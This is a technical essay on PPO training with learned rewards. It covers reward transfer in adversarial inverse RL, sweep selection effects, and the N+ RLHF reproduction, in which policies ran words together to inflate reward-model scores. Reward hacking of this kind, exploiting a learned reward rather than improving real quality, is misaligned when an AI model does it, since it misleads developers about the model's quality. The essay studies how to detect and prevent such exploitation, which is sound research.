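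When the reward keeps updating, a tight clip range or few epochs keep the policy from moving far before the discriminator trains on its new behaviour. Several policy updates per discriminator update give the policy longer to exploit the same discriminator errors. With a frozen reward, smaller updates only postpone exploitation, as they do in RLHF.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the two uses of a reward. The task was to move a point to the centre of a plane within five steps, given four demonstrations that each started from a different place. All methods trained their policies with PPO. Guided cost learning and f-IRL, like AIRL, build on the maximum-entropy objective. The numbers are final squared distances from the goal, averaged over three training runs.

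| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy on the frozen reward, same starting area | New policy on the frozen reward, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning produced the best policy during reward learning but the worst one afterwards, on the same task and from the same starting area. Good imitation during reward learning therefore doesn't show that the learned reward will work on its own.

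AIRL probably failed from new starting places because its reward was too flat there, not because PPO exploited it. The reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low everywhere else, so PPO had little to learn from when it started between the arms. With three times as many steps, PPO found the centre and the distance fell to 0.08. If PPO had been exploiting the reward, more training would probably have made the result worse.

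BC-IRL avoids the X-shaped reward by training the reward to produce a policy that imitates the expert. After each PPO update on the current reward, the method measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states. It then differentiates this error through the PPO update, which shows how a change in the reward would have changed the policy, and adjusts the reward to reduce the error. PPO also explores states outside the demonstrations, so the reward must guide the policy there too. In the point task, the learned reward looked like a bowl centred on the goal.

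### Transfer to new goals, mazes and bodies

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations covered targets in a 20 cm cube. The researchers then enlarged the cube and either trained a new policy on the frozen reward or reused the old policy without further training.

| Side of the cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy |
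|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

At moderate distances, both rewards transferred better than the policies learned with them. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did no better than its old policy or than simply copying the expert's actions, which succeeded 35% of the time. BC-IRL was still far ahead at 76%, despite a standard deviation of 16 points over three runs. The ranking was the same when the test excluded the region that the demonstrations covered.

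These tests change only where the task starts or ends. Fu, Luo and Levine instead changed the dynamics. They first used random environments with 16 states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, and a shaped advantage function when it could also depend on the action. After they changed the transitions, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the policy from the other reward did little better than acting at random.

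They then moved a wall in a maze so that the path to the goal ran along the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on rewards that used actions followed their old path into the wall, much as the robot in the grid did.

In the hardest test, a reward was learned from a four-legged robot running forwards, and then two of the robot's legs were shrunk and disabled. The scores are averages over five runs.

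| What the researchers transferred | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Policy from GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from an older method that classifies whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward, for comparison | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its two good legs, which no demonstration had shown. Its score was 41% of what the same optimiser achieved on the true reward. The gap could come from exploitation, a reward that gives too little guidance, or both. Plotting the learned reward against the true one during retraining would help distinguish these causes.

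Restricting the reward to states also reduced performance in ordinary imitation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that used actions and 891.9 with one that didn't. The expert scored 1,811.2. A designer who chose between the two rewards by imitation score would have picked the one less likely to work after the dynamics changed.

### PPO for learning the reward, SAC for reusing it

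Several later studies replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience many times and counts entropy as part of the return. With SAC, Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got good imitation but mixed transfer. The learned reward worked well enough in the shifted maze, though results varied widely between runs, but it failed on the robot with disabled legs. Arnob also trained SAC on the true reward for the disabled robot and reached an average of 1,089. If the two simulations are comparable, TRPO's 315.5 was well below what the robot could achieve, and AIRL's 130.3 looks even weaker.

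Arnob's method also left out the −log π term and trained the policy on *g* directly. In a test with one random seed, the policy imitated the expert much better with this change. SAC already adds an entropy term, so using the original reward would have counted entropy twice.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned rewards with either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on each reward with either algorithm. They tested five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three were between mazes, one was to the robot with disabled legs, and one was to a robot with legs twice as long.

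| | Reuse with PPO | Reuse with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned with PPO | Good in the simplest maze transfer | Best overall, close to SAC on the true reward |
| Reward learned with SAC | Poor | Poor |

The order was reversed in plain imitation, where SAC learned faster and came closer to the expert than PPO on four simulated movement tasks. The good transfers didn't depend on a lucky stopping point, since they held up when Zhang, Liu and colleagues froze the maze reward at six points between 4 and 5 million training steps and the robot's reward at six points between 9 and 10 million.

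They explain the difference by SAC's entropy term. If the expert maximises reward alone and the learner maximises reward plus α times entropy, the inferred reward has to make up for the mismatch. In their theorem, a reward learned with SAC contains the extra term

γα E[log π\*(*a'* | *s'*)],

where π\* is the expert's policy and the average runs over the next state and action. This equals −γα times the expert's expected entropy in the next state. It depends on the old dynamics, so it becomes misleading when they change. PPO without an entropy bonus adds no such term. By the same argument, PPO with a bonus might add a smaller one, though the study did not test this.

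However, the theorem's extra term disappears when the expert always takes the single best action, because such an expert has zero entropy. The explanation therefore applies only to experts who act somewhat randomly.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up with two of the same authors, instead attributes the same pattern to the variance from correcting old data with probability ratios. But SAC in its usual form doesn't use those ratios, while PPO does after its first gradient step.

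They also argue that AIRL itself is not at fault. They claim that a state-only reward is recoverable exactly when the rank of **P** − **I** is one less than the number of states, where **P** is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and **I** is the identity matrix. Large random environments, they say, almost always meet this condition. The chessboard is a counterexample to the rank condition. When a robot alternates between one white and one black square, **P** − **I** has rank 1, which meets the condition, but the bonus for white squares still goes undetected.

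Experiments showed an advantage to learning the reward with PPO, but the cause is not settled. PPO and SAC may have produced different behaviour during training, so that the discriminator had different things to rule out, but this has not been tested. The results for reuse are more relevant to exploitation. SAC, the more efficient optimiser, got more true reward than PPO from the same frozen reward, so stronger optimisation of a frozen reward helped in these tasks, at least for as long as the runs lasted.

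### Human demonstrations and inspection of the reward

Most of this evidence rests on demonstrations from trained policies. Fu, Luo and Levine used policies trained with TRPO, and Arnob used SAC. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of design choices, testing more than 50 of them with over 500,000 trained agents. They found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and they warn that algorithms selected on artificial data may perform badly on human demonstrations. A trained policy comes close to meeting the assumption that the expert is optimal for some reward. People tire, hesitate and change their minds, and maximum-entropy IRL has to treat all of that as random choice or as part of the reward. Settings that work best on artificial demonstrations therefore need to be tested again on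 human ones.

Designers can also inspect a reward before they freeze it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on contingent features of the environment. Such a reward can work perfectly until the feature changes. But the methods also often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter. This can happen with shaping, because a shaped reward may vary greatly from state to state without affecting the best policy.

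*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as readable program code, and an evolutionary search keeps the versions that best explain the expert's trajectories. The researchers trained policies on these rewards in simulated robots, a gridworld with written instructions and a set of Android phone tasks. The policies did well compared with both imitation learning and reinforcement learning on the true reward. A person can check the code for loopholes, which is hardly possible with a neural network, but people also miss them, as the hand-written reward in the boat race shows.

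### IRL for language models

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how IRL could replace supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The IRL version has the same objective but requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. Training then alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, as in other IRL methods.

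The main argument for the extra work is that errors accumulate when a policy copies demonstrations. If a policy starts producing nonsense with probability 0.001 per token and never recovers, as in the entropy-bonus example, a 100-token response contains about 5 bad tokens on average and a 200-token response about 19, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad tokens. The paper cites a bound for copying that likewise grows with the square of the length. IRL can reduce the problem because the policy trains on its own responses, including those that have started to go wrong.

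Changed dynamics matter less for ordinary text than for robots, since the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. They matter more for language models that operate websites or phones, because the same click may lead somewhere else after the site or app is updated. Whether the reward is frozen or keeps updating matters in all three settings. A reward model trained only to distinguish skilled writers' text from that of early versions of a policy may have learned any feature that separates the two, such as spelling or typical length. If developers freeze it and run PPO for thousands of iterations, the policy can perfect that feature without improving the rest of its writing.

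## Choosing settings when only the learned reward can be measured

Developers have to choose a clip range, a lambda and a KL coefficient whether the reward comes from comparisons or from demonstrations. They usually run a sweep, training many runs with different settings and keeping the one with the best score. If the only score is the learned reward, PPO and the sweep both optimise it.

### How a sweep selects for error

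Suppose a developer trains 20 runs whose true quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reward model's error on each run is also normally distributed with a variance of 1, and is independent of quality. The learned reward is the sum of the two, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the run with the highest learned reward scores on average 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points above the mean. By the regression formula for noisy rewards, half of that lead (1.32 points) comes from true quality and the other half from error. Selecting on true quality would have found a run that was on average 1.87 points above the mean.

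The sweep still helps in this example, and with 100 runs the winner would be 1.77 points above average in true quality. But it is optimistic to assume that the reward model's error is independent of true quality. A weak KL penalty, for instance, lets the policy find more of the reward model's errors and damages its responses, so runs with large errors tend to have low quality.

Suppose instead that the error has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with true quality. The learned reward's variance is then 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as before, and the winner again looks 2.64 points better than average. But true quality now changes by (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 points for each extra point of learned reward, so the winner's true quality is 0.66 points below average, and picking a run at random would be better. The learned rewards have the same distribution in both examples, so the developer can't tell from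 them which situation applies.

Choosing settings by learned reward is especially unreliable when a sweep varies only the KL coefficient. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, learned reward rose as the KL penalty weakened, so ranking those runs by it would favour the weakest penalty.

Trying fewer settings reduces the selection effect but may miss the settings that work. Orsini and colleagues tested random configurations of adversarial imitation learning on Humanoid, a simulated walking task. On their normalised scale, 90% of configurations scored at most 0.06 and 95% at most 0.30, while the best scored 1.02. A sample of twenty random configurations would have an 18% chance of including one from the top 1%. The researchers could identify the good configurations because the simulator gave them the true reward, which a designer with only human demonstrations doesn't have. *Hyperparameter selection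 for imitation learning* (Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) is devoted to choosing such settings.

### High rewards and bad summaries in the N+ study

A real sweep can go wrong in the same way. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Hugging Face and its academic partners reimplemented OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned each training stage separately. They ran four random seeds per model size.

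The reproduction achieved its main aim. Larger models gave more accurate reward models and better policies, and GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, however, reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but total reward after the penalty was still higher than in other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred these two runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. The reward models also differed by seed, so the scores are not strictly on one scale, but a developer who ranked the runs by PPO's objective, including the penalty, would probably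 have picked one of these two.

Accuracy on held-out human comparisons was a weak warning sign, at 62.8% for the smallest reward models and 66.9% and 68.9% for the larger sizes. Agreement with GPT-3.5 separated them much more clearly, at about 40% for the smallest, which is below chance, and 72.6% and 76.7% for the larger sizes. Part of that gap may reflect GPT-3.5's own preferences, since the smallest reward models agreed with human labellers more often than not. Even so, this test takes far less compute than a PPO run, and a result below 50% is a good reason to inspect the reward model first.

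Hugging Face saw something similar when it reproduced OpenAI's older code in 2023. On summarisation, the reward went up, but sample outputs showed that the policy had overfitted.

### Implementation details that change the measurements

The N+ study lists more than 20 implementation details. Several matter for tuning because getting them wrong corrupts the numbers developers use to compare runs.

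Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time. As a result, the probability ratio isn't 1 at the first gradient step, and the measured KL divergence becomes unreliable. Checking the first ratio reveals this problem, but not a related mistake with temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random. If the program applies a temperature when sampling but leaves it out of all its probability calculations, the first ratio is still 1. When Hugging Face informally tested this mistake, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

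Unfinished responses also need special treatment. The reward model's training loss applies only to its output at the end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no meaningful score. The N+ study gives such summaries a fixed score of −1, which penalizes them only if finished summaries score higher. One summary from a supervised model in the study scored −3.4, so under this rule the policy would have received a higher reward for leaving it unfinished. Hugging Face's current trainer can instead subtract a constant from an unfinished response's score.

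The reward model's outputs at earlier tokens are also untrained, and the N+ study found them almost always negative. A critic copied from the reward model starts with those values, so it predicts a low return until the summary is complete. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation of why such critics failed on long responses. The N+ study also initialized its critic this way, but its policies wrote at most 53 tokens.

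The study trained PPO with and without reward whitening, which subtracts the mean of the token rewards in a minibatch, divides by their standard deviation and adds the mean back. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, although summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it.

The formula suggests why the summaries became shorter. If *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation, a reward of *v* becomes

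*v*/*s* + *m*(1 − 1/*s*).

The second term is the same for every token. Suppose every summary has 50 tokens and scores 4, with no KL penalty. Then *m* is 0.08, *s* is 0.56 and the second term is −0.063. If the program applies this term only to the summary's tokens, adding ten tokens has the same effect as losing 0.35 points of learned reward. Rescaling can therefore add a length penalty, and it would add a length bonus if the mean were negative.

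### Published settings

The table compares PPO settings from several studies. Dashes mark values that the comparison leaves out.

| Source and year | Reward | Clip range | Lambda | Gamma | Entropy coefficient | KL coefficient | Epochs | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Learned, checked against a gold model | 0.2 | 0.95 | – | – | 0 in the main runs | – | Multiplier of 0.004 |
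| Hugging Face, 2023, from OpenAI's 2019 code | Learned | 0.2 | – | 1 | – | Adaptive, starting at 0.15 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Learned | – | 0.9 | – | – | 0.05 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Learned, checked against a gold model | 0.2 | 0.95 | – | – | 0 to 0.2 | – | – |
| Hugging Face, 2024 (N+ study) | Learned | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 | None listed | 0.05 | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
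| *(N, K)-Puzzle*, 2024 | Learned, checked by a program | 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 | – | – | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fu and colleagues, 2025 | Learned | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.999 | – | 0.005 | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | Checkable | – | 0.99 for the policy, 1 for the critic | – | – | 0 | – | – |

Many setups use a clip range of 0.2 and a lambda of 0.95, but this agreement is weak evidence that these values limit exploitation, because some of the setups have a common origin. The N+ study copied OpenAI's 2020 settings except for the learning rate, and Hugging Face's trainer, which is based on the N+ study, has the same defaults.

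The same setting can also have different effects in different studies. Gao and colleagues and the N+ study both used a clip range of 0.2, but Gao and colleagues split each epoch into 128 minibatches and the N+ study used one, so clipping had many more gradient steps in which to take effect in Gao's runs. Gao's learning rate is a multiplier on a base rate, so it can't be compared with the others. KL coefficients vary most across the table, and copying one is risky because reward scales differ.

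### What to monitor during a run

KL divergence from the reference policy is probably the most useful number to watch, because for a given reward model and training method, the true reward tends to peak at a similar KL. Hugging Face's trainer logs it separately from the KL divergence between consecutive policies, which can stay near zero while the KL from the reference grows. KL from the reference is summed over tokens, so it depends on response length. Fifty nats is nearly 1 nat per token in a 53-token summary, but only 0.05 in a 1,000-token answer. KL doesn't distinguish useful changes from exploitation, and its average can hide a few prompts on which the policy has moved very far.

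Response length is easy to track and catches the best-known exploit, but longer responses may also be better. In the N+ study, PPO summaries were longer than supervised ones, and win rates rose with length. The researchers therefore compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written reference, and PPO still won at every length. Tracking length does not detect exploits that leave it unchanged, and a hard token limit can hide a policy's tendency to write more.

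Perplexity falls when the policy becomes more predictable, as in the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed, but a fluent fabrication may hardly affect it. Entropy logs are also easy to misread. One of the two entropy measures in Hugging Face's trainer sums over the whole response, so it can stay flat while responses become longer and more predictable. For example, 50 tokens at 1 nat each give the same total as 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each. The other measure averages over positions and would fall.

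A developer should look at the whole distribution of learned rewards as well as its average. The N+ study's smallest reward models gave validation summaries an average score of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a maximum of about 8.3. If a policy's responses regularly score above 8.3, the reward model is rating them higher than anything in that set, and someone should read them. However, an exploit can also raise the scores of many responses from 2 to 5 without creating a visible tail, and a bounded reward compresses the tail.

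Clip fraction, the share of token updates that clipping affects, mostly reflects step size. It helps identify a learning rate that is too high, but a policy can move steadily towards an exploit with almost no clipping.

Critic error is easier to interpret as a share of the variance in returns. An average squared error of 0.25 leaves half the variance unexplained if the returns have a variance of 0.5, but only 5% if they have a variance of 5. A drop in the raw error can also be a bad sign, because scores are easy to predict when the policy writes nearly the same response every time.

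The trainer also periodically logs sample responses. Reading them would have immediately exposed the run-together words in the N+ study, though it is less useful for catching plausible factual errors.

### Checks from outside the training signal

An outside check is a measure of quality that PPO doesn't optimise. Even a quite noisy check can be a better basis for choosing a run than the learned reward. In the second sweep example, choosing by the scores of a judge whose error has a variance of 1 and is independent of everything else would give a run 1.32 points above average in true quality, whereas choosing by the learned reward gave one 0.66 points below average.

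A held-out reward model is the cheapest such judge for open-ended text and can score every checkpoint. It should have different training data and a different pretrained base from the reward model in the PPO loop, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with a common origin share errors. A general language model can also judge the text, but it may have its own biases. The N+ study could not determine whether GPT-3.5 favoured longer summaries for their length or their quality.

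Human comparisons are the closest measure of what the developers want, but they are expensive, and small samples are noisy. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If 20 runs were all as good as the baseline, the best would still appear to win about 54.7% of the time. People can also be fooled, as they were by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. It makes sense to narrow the field with a cheaper judge, then collect many human comparisons for the two or three finalists and ask the raters to check facts.

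A separate task with a known true reward, such as mathematics with checkable answers, can reveal two kinds of problem. If PPO can't raise the checkable reward, the problem is in the implementation or the optimiser settings. If accuracy in mathematics falls while PPO trains on a learned reward for helpfulness, the policy is losing abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. But a checkable task is a poor guide to the KL coefficient, because a weak penalty does less harm when the reward has few errors to exploit.

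A trial run with a gold reward model, set up like Gao and colleagues' experiment, is closer to the real problem. Developers run the sweep against the smaller learned reward model and use the gold model to measure quality. They still need to check the resulting ranking of settings on the real task, because the real reward model will have different errors.

### A tuning procedure

No study described here has tested the following steps as a whole. They are based on the findings for each setting and on the need to avoid using the learned reward to choose settings.

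1. **Fix a KL budget.** Run PPO once with conventional settings and a weak KL penalty, and save checkpoints at roughly 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats. Score them with an outside check and take the distance with the best score as the budget. Doubling the distance each time is usually fine enough, since the true reward changes slowly near its peak. A new reward model needs a new budget, and so does a large change in response length.

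2. **Stabilise the critic.** Freeze the policy and train the critic on observed returns until the share of variance it explains on new responses stops rising. Do this before comparing lambdas, because a poor critic makes low values look worse than they are. Confirm that the probability ratio is 1 at the first gradient step.

3. **Vary one setting at a time, with several seeds.** If a setting makes half of its runs collapse, a single run will miss the problem half the time, but four runs will all miss it only once in 16. Some settings need to change together. The clip range has little effect without enough gradient steps per batch, and rescaling the reward changes the strength of the KL penalty.

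4. **Compare runs at equal KL.** Use the checkpoint nearest the budget from each run, not the last one. Otherwise a setting that merely slows PPO down can look safer, and one that speeds it up can look more harmful. A higher learned reward at equal KL is not enough to pick a winner, because in Gao and colleagues' runs the KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance without raising the gold reward. An entropy bonus can add distance that has nothing to do with the reward, so runs with different bonuses need comparing at several distances.

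5. **Select on an outside check.** Rank the checkpoints with a judge that played no part in training, then compare the best two or three again on new prompts, with human judges if possible. The second comparison removes most of the luck that helped the winner in the first. If the remaining difference is within the margin of error, keep the setting that reached the same quality with less movement from the reference policy.
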